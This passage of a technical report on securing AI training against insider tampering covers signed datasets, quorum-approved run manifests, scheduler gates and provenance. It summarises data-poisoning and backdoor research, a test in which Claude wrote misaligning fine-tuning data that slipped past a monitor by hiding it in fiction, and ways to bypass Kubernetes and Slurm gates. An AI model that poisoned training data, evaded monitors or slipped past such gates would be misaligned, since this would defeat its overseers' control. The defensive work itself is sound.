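The two authors worry that security measures, including having several people authorize every filter update, slow companies down. They write of "significant productivity taxes" and call for research into versions that developers would find easier to use. They are also ambivalent about splitting knowledge of the filters among teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. This slows the work, may lead to worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who do know the pipeline. It also makes quorum approval harder, since someone allowed to see only the spam filter can't judge a change to anything else.

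A reasonable compromise would be to let engineers change filters freely in experiments and require quorum approval only for the version that produces data for a real training job. An engineer who tries 30 cutoffs in a week would then need approval once.

### Edits, swaps and web pages that change

Signed roots reliably stop silent edits and swapped files in storage, because the training machines reject any shard whose digest doesn't match. Digests also help when data changes between being listed and being downloaded. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit that gap. Many large image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright kept their maintainers from distributing the images. Users downloaded the images from those addresses, sometimes years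 later. By then some domains had expired, and anyone who bought one could serve different images from the old addresses.

The researchers examined ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Earlier attacks had often needed only 0.01%, which would have cost $60 in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two sets of several hundred million images.

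Carlini and colleagues' remedy for this "split-view" poisoning was to publish a SHA-256 digest beside each address and have the download software discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets had adopted it by the time their paper was published. It protects completely against this attack, but it also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original digests. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, about 60% of the images still available, many of which had presumably changed because a website resized or recompressed them. The researchers considered looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes, but attackers can craft images to fool those.

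An organization avoids the problem if it downloads everything once, keeps its own copy and signs that. But the data could already be bad on the day of the download. Wikipedia, for example, made its snapshots on known dates and went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before the snapshot reached it, and the poison would stay in the snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live page an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, if the site did nothing to limit or block the edits. Checking the snapshot's digest would not have revealed the poison, because the digest would have been computed with the poison already in the snapshot.

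Giving moderators more time helps more against this attack than hashing does. By the researchers' figures, a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits moderators undo from 50% to 90%. General crawls of the web are even harder to verify because, as the NSA notes, nobody curated an original version whose digests a user could compare.

### Unchanged data can still be harmful

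Signing a dataset also protects any poisoned data already in it, so it matters how much an attacker needs to insert before the dataset is signed. Researchers used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that poisoning would become harder as datasets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiments of this kind at the time. Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 250 documents comes from these experiments.

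They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

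The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

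The number 250 may not hold for other backdoors or other kinds of data. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and a backdoor that makes a model act harmfully in a complicated situation may need more examples. The researchers worked with text, so the number may be quite different for drone video. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. Their documents averaged 1,680 tokens, not the 1,150 that Banerjee and Aarne assumed. Using the longer length raises Banerjee and Aarne's estimate of the poison needed for a very large model from 287 million tokens to 420 million, which is still only 0.00042% of the data.

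Even if the true number were ten times higher, reading samples would be close to useless for a large dataset. Suppose 250 bad documents are hidden among a billion, and the approvers read 10,000 at random. Each document has a 250 in 1,000,000,000 chance of being bad, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00000025)^10,000 ≈ 0.0025,

or about 0.25%. For an even chance they would have to read almost 2.8 million documents. At a minute each, that is some 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work, and it assumes that they recognize the bad document when they see it.

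Random sampling works much better on small datasets. If 250 of 20,000 fine-tuning examples are bad, reading 100 at random gives a 72% chance of finding at least one. A quorum's time is therefore better spent reviewing the small, influential datasets used late in training than the bulk of the raw data.

Software can screen every document in a dataset, but an attacker can tailor data to pass the screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which the researchers had Claude write examples intended to misalign a small research model during fine-tuning. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practice against it. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favored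 the attacker, and such monitors are one of several defenses. But an insider who can run a filter as often as they like is in much the same position, which is a reason to limit who can query the filter as well as who can change it.

Checking datasets one at a time can miss problems that appear only when they are mixed. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before this training. They then trained it on a mixture of 20% such examples and 80% clean examples without the instruction. It gave misaligned answers 16% of the time when the instruction was present, and no more often than before when it was absent. The clean examples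 had apparently taught the model to connect the bad behavior with the instruction.

These were small models and purpose-built datasets. Still, two datasets could each pass their tests but be harmful when combined, so approvers should test and sign the combination that a job will use.

### Data that does not exist yet

Some training data doesn't exist when the approvers sign. In reinforcement learning, the drone's steering program flies in the simulator and then learns from those flights, perhaps within minutes. The flights depend on the current weights, which change throughout training, so approvers can't sign the flight data in advance. They can instead sign the generator, which consists of the simulator, the reward function, the list of scenarios, the starting weights and the random seeds.

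This stops anyone from quietly editing the simulator so that a hospital counts as an empty field, but it doesn't determine what the program will learn in the simulator. Suppose a bug keeps the simulator from registering the hospital's airspace above 500 meters. If the program discovers that it can cross at 510 meters without losing points, it will learn to do so, even though a quorum approved every component. The cluster can save each flight to write-once storage and sign the digests during training. Investigators can study these records later, but by then the flights will have already changed the weights.

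Synthetic data, which a model or a program generates, is easier to handle because it can usually wait for approval. The air force can generate 100,000 artificial snow scenes, freeze them as shards and put them through the same approval as camera video. It should also record which model made each sample, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend because of an effect called *subliminal learning*. A model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, provided that both derive from the same base model. A reviewer could study such data closely and find nothing wrong. The record at least shows when data comes from the model in training or a closely related one, and Banerjee and Aarne advise special scrutiny in that case.

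Live feedback is harder to secure. Companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that someone could pollute this process by deliberately encouraging wrong answers. The NSA wants organizations to hold user feedback to the same security standards as other training data and to retest the model whenever they add some. Approvers can sign the rules of collection, such as who may give ratings and how many. But if each account may give 50 ratings and 250 poisoned examples are enough to corrupt the model, an attacker needs only five accounts. The rules limit each account's influence but can't identify dishonest ratings.

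For armed forces, the hardest case is data from the field, because there is no generator to sign and the enemy can influence what is recorded. A drone can sign its own video so that nobody can swap the file in transit without detection. The signature shows that this camera recorded the scene, but not that the scene was what it appeared to be. An enemy who knows that the air force retrains on recent video could drive supply trucks around for several weeks with red crosses on their roofs. Annotators would correctly label them as trucks, and the next model might then mistake real ambulances for trucks.

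The air force can bring field data under quorum approval by collecting it in batches, say weekly, and freezing, examining and signing each batch before any model learns from it. This gives analysts time to notice that an unusual number of trucks have red crosses. But the model is always at least a week behind, which is too long if the enemy repaints its vehicles every three days. Smaller batches shorten the delay but leave less time to examine each one. The approvers can limit the damage by capping the share of new field data in any version and by testing each new model on older video that the enemy could not have influenced.

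## Schedulers that refuse unapproved training jobs

Signatures on code and datasets have no effect until a machine checks them. The scheduler is the natural place to enforce this check for training, because every ordinary job passes through it before reaching the processors. Google has published the fullest account of such a check, which it runs on Borg, its cluster management system.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

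As Google described the process in May 2024, a job reaches its machines in five steps.

1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a finished program. It also issues a signed certificate that lists the sources, the build settings and the digest of the result.
3. The job's configuration goes through the same review as the code, so nobody can change a command-line setting at launch.
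4. When someone submits the job, Borg's central controller checks the program and configuration against a policy. If they comply, the controller gives the job an identity certificate, which the job needs to request data from other systems.
5. At least once a day, another process compares the running jobs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

Step 4 applies even to employees who have permission to launch the job, and policy changes also require review. The volume of checks is evidently manageable. *Using Binary Authorization to boost supply chain security* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) describes the method as still in use at Google, where every week Borg launches more than 4 billion containers, which are packages that each hold a program and the software it depends on. Google first ran the checks in a monitoring mode that blocked nothing, and its staff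 spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually start with enforcement.

Sending a notice, as in step 5, would be too weak for training. The owner of a web service can replace it after it has run for a day under an outdated policy, but a training job keeps changing the weights all that day. A training cluster should therefore save a checkpoint and pause the job.

The certificate in step 4 matters more than the refusal to launch. If a gate only blocked the launch command, an engineer who logged in to a training machine could start the program by hand, and it would read the dataset just as an approved job would. If the storage system requires a certificate, the hand-started program still runs, but it has no data to train on and can't save its result to official storage. This also covers ways around the scheduler that the designers never thought of. In 2019, Google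 described the change as a move from job identity to code identity, meaning that the storage system grants access to one reviewed piece of code rather than to an account and therefore everyone who can use it.

Withholding certificates doesn't help if somebody has already copied the dataset to an unprotected disk. An administrator may also be able to steal the certificate from an approved job while it runs. Certificates should therefore expire within hours and give access only to the files the job needs.

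Google says that human review of code before it runs works poorly for some work, including iterative machine-learning development. It uses other controls there, which it doesn't describe. Development jobs without access to sensitive data may also run under looser rules. An air force therefore can't simply copy Google's system for training. But the difficulty is mostly with experiments, in which an engineer may change the code twenty times a day. A final training run launches once, and the team has probably planned it for days, so it can wait for two signatures.

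### The same gate in Kubernetes and Slurm

Most organizations don't have Borg, but they can build a similar gate with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers. Every request to start a *Pod*, a group of one or more containers, goes to a central API server. The server checks who sent the request and whether they have permission, then passes it to its *admission controllers*, which can reject it.

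*Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes a working example at the payments company Block, a controller that looks up the signature on each container image and checks it against a trusted key. The controller also reads signed statements about the build, which can show, for instance, whether the code came from a branch that requires two approvals. An ordinary job is refused if the controller does not answer within ten seconds. The controller reuses results for up to an hour to keep up during large rollouts, so a withdrawn approval may still count for that long.

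This design has two weaknesses that would matter to an air force. Block has an alert for outages in which the controller lets Pods through in "system namespaces", the areas reserved for the cluster's own infrastructure. Anyone who can start a Pod there could run an unapproved job by waiting for an outage or causing one. The controller also checks only programs, so a properly signed training program will train on whatever dataset is specified in its launch settings. To prevent this, the gate needs a signed list of the job's other inputs.

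Admission control covers only requests that go through the API server. Kubernetes' documentation lists four ways to bypass admission control. The simplest is to use *static Pods*, which the agent on each machine starts from files in a local folder. A static Pod that fails admission control still runs, but the API server doesn't list it. An attacker can also contact the machine's agent directly, write to the cluster's database, or use the local software that starts containers. An archived US military hardening rule, *The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods*, has the highest severity rating. Withholding credentials also helps against static Pods, because they can't load secrets from the cluster, although they can read files on their own machine.

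A privileged user can also delete the admission policy. Ordinary policies are objects inside Kubernetes, which doesn't let them block changes to policies because that could lock administrators out. Kubernetes' *Admission Policies That Can't Be Deleted* (2026) describes an experimental feature that loads policies from files on the API server's disk before the server accepts any requests. These policies can protect the ordinary ones, and nobody can remove them through the API. Anyone who can edit the files can still change them, so write access to that disk needs a quorum as well. If a cluster has several API servers, each reads its own copy, and an attacker might alter only one. Kubernetes publishes a digest of each server's policy files so operators can spot a difference.

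Many research clusters use Slurm, a scheduler designed for supercomputers. Its closest equivalent is a job-submission plugin, which an administrator must install and turn on. According to the *Job Submit Plugin API* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the plugin can examine and reject every submission, whichever command the user chose. Slurm runs it again when someone modifies a job. The plugin is usually a short script, and only one copy can run at a time, so a slow check delays the whole cluster. Only the *sbatch* launch command sends the job's environment variables to the scheduler. If the script looks for the approval in those variables and skips the check when it finds nothing, every interactive job gets through.

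An organization can check a job again when Slurm assigns machines to it, possibly days after submission. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* describes scripts that run at that point, some on the head node and others on each training machine. If the head-node script fails, a batch job goes back to the queue and an interactive job ends. If the script on a training machine fails, Slurm takes that machine out of service. An organization should therefore refuse jobs at the head node. Otherwise, a malicious user could shut down the cluster by submitting one bad job after another.

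These hooks make Slurm a reasonable equivalent for blocking launches. To match Borg's stronger protection, the organization would also need a service that gives approved jobs short-lived keys to the storage system.

### A run manifest

Approvers need one document that fixes everything the job will use. Part of this is already common practice. The team behind *GneissWeb* (2025), an IBM dataset, specifies each training run's settings and data in a file and submits the file for review before automated training begins. A run manifest adds digests, limits and signatures. For the air force's winter retraining, it might read:

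```
job:            118, winter retraining
serial:         2026-000118
cluster:        north-2
container:      sha256:9b1e...
code commit:    41c7...
settings:       sha256:e0d2...   (includes data proportions)
dataset root:   sha256:5a90...   (winter dataset, version 8)
checkpoint:     sha256:c36f...   (last year's model)
max compute:    5,500 GPU-hours
max restarts:   20
output:         /release-candidates/winter-118/
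start before:   12 December 2026, 18:00 UTC
finish by:      19 December 2026, 18:00 UTC
```

The job should take 64 graphics processors (GPUs) 72 hours, or 4,608 GPU-hours, and the limit leaves about 20% for lost work. The approval has two deadlines because with only a start deadline, a job could crash, wait for months and then resume.

Suppose there are four approvers: Ben and Chloe from engineering, a data officer named Dana and a security officer named Emil. The rule is 2-of-4, and the two must have different roles. This leaves five of the six possible pairs, since Ben and Chloe can't approve a job together. When Ana submits the job, the gate runs this check:

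```
function admit(job, manifest, signatures):
    on any error or timeout: REFUSE

    if now > manifest.start_before:             REFUSE
    if manifest.cluster != this_cluster:        REFUSE

    people = empty set
    roles  = empty set
    for each sig in signatures:
        a = policy.find_approver(sig.public_key)
        if a is missing:                        skip this sig
        if a.person == job.requester:           skip this sig
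        if not valid(sig, digest(manifest)):    skip this sig
        add a.person to people
        add a.role   to roles
    if size(people) < 2 or size(roles) < 2:     REFUSE

    for item in container, code, settings, dataset, checkpoint:
        if job[item] != manifest[item]:         REFUSE
    if job.output != manifest.output:           REFUSE
    if job.gpu_hours > manifest.max_compute:    REFUSE

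    if not mark_used(manifest.serial):          REFUSE
    grant credential: read the listed inputs,
                      write only to manifest.output
```

If Ben signs twice with different keys, the set of people still contains one name. But the policy must give each person exactly one role, because if Ben also had a data officer's key, he and Chloe would pass as two people with two roles.

The gate marks the serial number as used only after the job passes every other check, so that a typing error in the request doesn't waste the approval. It has to check that the number is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step, because otherwise two copies of the job submitted at the same moment could both pass.

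The gate compares digests but doesn't compute them from the files, because hashing 10 terabytes takes far longer than the ten seconds Block's controller allows. The approved loading program computes the digests later, as it reads the checkpoint and the dataset.

### Jobs that change after approval

A manifest describes a job at launch, and much of the work on a training cluster doesn't keep to its launch settings.

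Once an engineer opens an interactive session on a training machine, the approved digests no longer limit what runs there. The practical solution is to let these sessions run without a quorum but give them no credential for the release folder. If an experiment succeeds, the engineer writes a manifest and reruns the experiment as an ordinary job.

An approved job can also give its owner an interactive session on the machine running it. Slurm has a module that stops users from logging in to machines where they have no job running (SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*). Ana has a job running, so the module would let her in, and she could alter files during training. The module also always admits the root user, the account with full control of the machine. Machines that train release candidates should block all logins by job owners, and root access should require quorum approval.

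In a hyperparameter sweep, an engineer trains many versions of a model with different settings to find the best. Approvers can sign one manifest for the whole sweep, since approving each run separately would be pointless. The manifest might allow 40 runs with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) between 0.00001 and 0.001, under a shared compute limit. It should allow ranges only for settings that mainly affect how well the model learns. A setting that determines what the model learns to do, such as the penalty for entering a hospital's airspace, needs an exact value.

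AI agents make sweeps much larger. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents submitted 1,500 trials of at most 2.7 GPU-hours each in one set of experiments. Some trials failed a syntax check, so the agents were evidently changing code as well as numbers, and a list of permitted ranges would not have covered the code changes. Such agents need the same treatment as interactive sessions, with freedom to experiment but no write access to the release folder.

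Hardware fails so often that restarts can't wait for people to approve them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a cluster of 504 GPUs and notes that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours. On Lablup's cluster, the median interval between automatic retries was 11 minutes. If a job on its 480 training GPUs crashed at 11 p.m. and waited until 7 a.m. for two signatures, the GPUs would sit idle for a total of 3,840 GPU-hours.

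The original approval should therefore cover restarts, but only with the same inputs and from a checkpoint that this job saved. Since nobody can know that checkpoint's digest in advance, the cluster can sign each checkpoint together with the manifest's serial number as the job writes it, and the loading program can check the signature on restart. Without this check, an insider could crash the job, swap the checkpoint and let the automatic restart load the altered one.

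The limit on restarts can't be very tight. Lablup recorded 73 attempts across 12 chains of automatic retries, about six per chain, and only a third of the chains ended in success. Slurm gives its head-node script a restart count, which the script can compare with the limit in the manifest.

People also change long runs on purpose. ByteDance's runs can last for months and receive continuous updates to data and code, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The company's system applies some changes without releasing the machines. It holds others until the next hardware failure and includes them in the restart, which avoids a separate interruption. A gate that automatically allows restarts would therefore also allow any new code included in them.

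A change should require an amended manifest with two new signatures. The manifest should name the original manifest, the new digest and the training step at which the change begins. This need not slow the work much. If a change is going to wait until the next failure, engineers can collect the signatures in the meantime. For urgent adjustments, approvers can agree on limits in advance, such as letting an engineer cut the learning rate to no less than a tenth of its original value if training becomes unstable.

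Stopping a training job early also changes it, and usually one person decides to do so. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) report in *SAKURAONE* that user-canceled jobs accounted for 73.5% of GPU time on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. Teams commonly set a generous maximum length and stop the job when the results level off. Requiring a quorum for each early stop would be impractical, but the cluster should record who stopped the job and which checkpoint they chose.

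The gate only controls jobs on clusters that have it. An engineer could still take the data to a contractor's machines or rent GPUs with a credit card. To limit this, the air force can keep its datasets and checkpoints from leaving its systems, and can refuse to release any weights that lack a signed record from a gated cluster.

### How many approvals people can handle

Suppose the air force's cluster runs 2,000 jobs a week, and each of two approvers needs 15 minutes to examine a manifest. If every job needs approval, the work comes to

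2,000 × 2 × 15 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours a week.

That is 250 hours a week for each of the four approvers, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. If each spent 40 hours a week only on reviews, they would have 2.4 minutes per review and would probably sign almost everything.

If only 2% of the jobs can write to the release-candidate folder, reviewing those 40 jobs takes 20 hours a week, or five hours per approver. The approvers could even spend 45 minutes on each job.

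The 2% is an assumption, but data from real clusters suggest it is reasonable. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that pretraining, the long first phase of training, made up 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of GPU time on one cluster, and 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of GPU time on another. Most of the jobs were evaluations. On the Japanese cluster, Konishi and colleagues found that 76.9% of jobs used a single machine, while the 3.3% that used 17 or more accounted for 73.3% of GPU time.

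Requiring approval only for large jobs would miss some of the most dangerous ones. A few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a task. Fine-tuning mostly ran on 3 to 16 machines in the Japanese project, and it can need even fewer. In a benchmark test on the same cluster, a single machine with eight GPUs fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters in 28 minutes, using less than four GPU-hours. The test used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights.

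An engineer can also split a large job to stay under the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 GPU-hours, the winter retraining, which takes 4,608 GPU-hours, can run as five jobs of about 922 each, with each job after the first starting from the previous job's checkpoint. The scheduler could add up the compute behind each checkpoint, but this requires a complete record of every checkpoint's ancestry, and the total would still not catch the 28-minute job.

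Sorting jobs by what they can write to works better. If an engineer splits a job into pieces, each piece still needs two signatures to write to the release folder. Copying a finished model into that folder must also require two signatures, or the engineer could train the model elsewhere and move it there.

The rule also has to cover jobs that produce inputs for release candidates, such as those that train a data filter or generate synthetic scenes. If these make up another 3% of jobs, the total rises to 100 jobs and 50 hours of review a week, or 12.5 hours for each approver. That workload is heavy but possible. A larger share would require more approvers or combined manifests.

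### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered" with model training tasks, Fortune (2024) reported. The company then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) described the alleged target as infrastructure for training large language models. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project in its commercialization technology team but no official projects or other business operations. These remain allegations, and the public accounts give few technical details.

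The checks that would have applied depend on where the code was. If the intern altered code in a shared repository, a colleague would have seen the change during mandatory review. If he altered files after review, the gate would have detected that their digest no longer matched the manifest. If he changed a program that was already running, neither check would have worked, and the defense would have been to keep him from logging in to those machines.

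The bigger problem is that this was a research project, so under the 2% rule its jobs would probably have needed no approval, and nobody would have checked the manifest. Quorum approval for release candidates doesn't protect colleagues' experiments, even though disrupting research for months can do serious damage.

As a simpler check, each researcher could sign a manifest for their own job, and the cluster would refuse to run the job if its code or data didn't match the digests in the manifest. Software could sign automatically at submission, without needing a reviewer. This would stop researchers from quietly changing the files that someone else's job loads, though not from sabotaging their own jobs.

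### Approval built into the chip

All of these gates depend on software that somebody administers. Several researchers have proposed moving the check into the AI chip itself, which could also cover clusters whose owners have no gate or don't want one. Their proposals are mainly meant for governments and international agreements, not for a company's internal controls.

*Offline licensing* is simpler. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes giving each chip a computing budget and requiring outside authorization to continue once the budget is used up. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides the mechanism into a license, a meter and a way to slow or stop the chip. The meter might count clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly measure the work done. For the winter retraining, 5,500 GPU-hours across 64 chips would be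 about 86 hours per chip. If issuing a license required two signatures, no one person could extend the run.

This kind of license limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. The chip could use its 86 hours to train on poisoned data. Unused hours could also be pooled across chips, so 1,000 chips with 20 hours left on each could supply 20,000 GPU-hours for a run that nobody approved. The scheme also depends on protecting the signing keys, which could otherwise be used to forge licenses.

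*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, the flexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys. The second processor could enforce rules, such as requiring a license for training above a certain size or approval from several states for a large training run. In principle, it could also check a run manifest, which would stop even an administrator with full control of the machine from starting a different job.

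The proposal directly uses a quorum to control the rules on the chip. In an earlier version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the processor accepts new software only if k of n authorized parties have signed it. Chips that miss a regular update, perhaps every three months, stop working. This requirement keeps the chips current but gives the signers great power over the owners. As a safeguard, the designers suggest a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size.

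Neither approach looks ready for an air force to rely on in 2026. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years and were unsure how much security it would achieve. They were building a prototype from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. In 2025 they were still confident that some version was feasible, but warned that early versions might have to settle for weaker security and simpler rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* called research on AI licensing in hardware "nascent". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers modifications ranging from software changes, which could be deployed sooner, to custom hardware, which would be more secure. Software versions would be easier to tamper with, and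 resistance to tampering is the main reason to put the check in the chip.

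## Proving that finished weights came from approved inputs

The gate in front of the training cluster checks what goes into a job. Three days later, the winter retraining has written its weights to the output folder, and the people deciding on the release need to know whether these files came from job 118. They can't determine this from the signatures on the run manifest, because nobody knew the digest of the new weights when the approvers signed. An insider who can write to the folder could carry out the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne describe, and every approval for job 118 would still be valid.

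Folder permissions help, since the gate lets only the approved job write there. But SLSA warns against inferring that a file is genuine from an organization's access rules. These rules are almost impossible to get right and keep right, and people nearly always end up on the access lists. SLSA instead recommends provenance, a signed record of how the file was produced. For job 118, the record has to link the digest of the finished weights to the approved manifest.

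### Build records for ordinary software

Software companies already keep such records for compiling, the step that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. An attacker can tamper with the program at this step even if reviewers have approved every line of the source. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the company's build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behavior during each build.

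SLSA's Build Track addresses this with three levels.

- Level 1: the build process produces a record that identifies the program by its digest and describes how the process made it. This catches honest mistakes, but the record is trivial to forge.
- Level 2: a hosted build platform, not an engineer's own computer, generates and signs the record. Anyone who changes the program afterwards leaves it with a digest that no longer matches.
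- Level 3: the platform gives every build a fresh, isolated environment and keeps its signing key away from the steps the engineer wrote. Forging a record then means exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most adversaries.

At Levels 2 and 3, the engineer who requests a build chooses the code and the parameters, but the platform writes the record.

For the format, SLSA recommends *in-toto*, an open framework for signed statements about the steps of a supply chain. Each statement names a file by its digest and then asserts something about it. With the fields of SLSA's provenance format put into plain words, the record for job 118 might read:

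```
output:      sha256:77d0...   (new winter weights)
process:     release-candidate training, template 3
request:     run manifest sha256:ab12..., serial 2026-000118
inputs read: container, code, settings, dataset root, checkpoint
platform:    north-2 training service
started:     10 December 2026, 09:14 UTC
finished:    13 December 2026, 11:02 UTC
signed by:   key of the north-2 training service
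```

SLSA's rule on fetched inputs is too loose for models. Even at Level 3, the list of inputs that a build fetched only has to be complete on a "best effort" basis, and for a model that list includes the training data. But the parameters of the request must be complete. An air force can therefore include the manifest's digest, which also covers the dataset root, in the parameters and have the platform block reads of anything the manifest doesn't list.

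SLSA also lets the user's own build steps report the digest of the output. Training code that did this could report the digest of any file, so instead the storage system should compute the digest when the job writes the weights.

### Why a second training run proves little

A customer can check an ordinary program by rebuilding it if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same inputs give bit-for-bit identical output. A second, independent platform can then confirm the first one's record. Model weights change at every training step and have no such reference, and a second run on ordinary hardware often produces different weights.

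The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 1000.4 rounds to 1000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different hardware combines the partial sums in different orders.

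*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes of differences between training runs. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Different makes of processor generate different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of machines usually changes the order in which the model sees its training data. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a tiny early difference carries through the rest of the run.

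Many machine-learning programs have a "deterministic mode", which gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, but may give a different result on a different kind of processor. An auditor who repeats job 118 on a different kind and gets slightly different weights can't tell whether rounding or tampering caused the difference.

Training is also less orderly than compiling. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), notes that training often consists of improvised steps that are not recorded in any central configuration. Engineers may also change a job while it runs, and specialized hardware makes it harder to isolate the job from outside influence.

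There are three main ways to get a trustworthy record anyway. A training service that the engineers can't alter can sign it, the processor can sign it, or an auditor can repeat parts of the run under conditions that produce the same numbers.

### A training service that signs the record

Google has been extending its software controls to models. In April 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that the company was adopting SLSA's format to sign model provenance. The record ties each model to the service account (an account belonging to an application rather than a person) that trained it. Google can then check that its models were signed with the expected keys, so an insider can't overwrite the weights undetected.

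For the air force, the process could work like this.

1. The gate passes the approved manifest to a training service that a separate team runs. Ana, who requested the job, can't log in to it.
2. The service starts the job in a fresh environment that can read only the inputs on the manifest.
3. When the job ends, the storage system computes the digest of the new weights.
4. The service signs the record with a key that the training code can't reach.
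5. Before a release, software checks the signature, finds the manifest by its digest and confirms that two approvers signed that manifest.

Step 2 is the hard one. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to record what a job read. The libraries that load data can log it, but jobs can read data in many other ways. Low-level logs of every file access miss less, but it is often hard to tell which dataset or model an entry refers to. The ideal is a sandbox that blocks everything outside the manifest, but it works only if the organization requires every job to run inside it. Google considered full sandboxing difficult and costly for training and was exploring the file-access logs as a substitute. Logs can reveal an unapproved input afterwards, but only the sandbox stops the job from reading it. An air force that wants an enforced rule therefore needs the sandbox, at least for release candidates.

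Signing takes almost no time, but computing the digests is slower. At one gigabyte per second, a processor core needs over two minutes for a 140-gigabyte checkpoint. Google's open-source signing library can sign every checkpoint, which protects restarts, but its developers left the feature off by default because of the delay. The larger drawback is that the service has to offer standard training programs that engineers can reuse but not modify during a run, which many researchers will find restrictive.

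Engineers often change the trained weights file before loading it onto the drone. For example, they may *quantize* the weights, which means converting them to less precise numbers so that the model runs faster on a small computer. This creates a new file with a new digest, and someone could tamper with it during the conversion. Each step therefore needs its own record, linked to the one before. With in-toto, an organization can write a policy that sets the order of the steps and who may carry out each one, and the release check can reject a model if any record in the chain is missing.

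This approach is weakest against the training service's own staff, because an administrator who controls the service or its signing key can sign a record for any file. This risk is an accepted part of SLSA's design, which aims to concentrate trust in a few well-protected platforms and then automatically check everything they produce. This is much better than trusting every engineer who can write to a folder, but changes to the service and any use of its key outside normal jobs should also require quorum approval.

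### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's operator and can prove what code it runs. This proof is called *remote attestation*. With a TEE, the air force could avoid having to trust most of the service's administrators.

1. As the protected area starts up, the hardware computes digests of the firmware, the operating system and other software it loads. These digests are called *measurements*.
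2. A verifier on another machine sends a random number. The processor signs that number together with the measurements, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
3. The verifier compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If they match, training can start.
4. The software inside the protected area computes the digests of the dataset and the starting checkpoint, trains the model, and signs a record with the digests of the inputs and the new weights.

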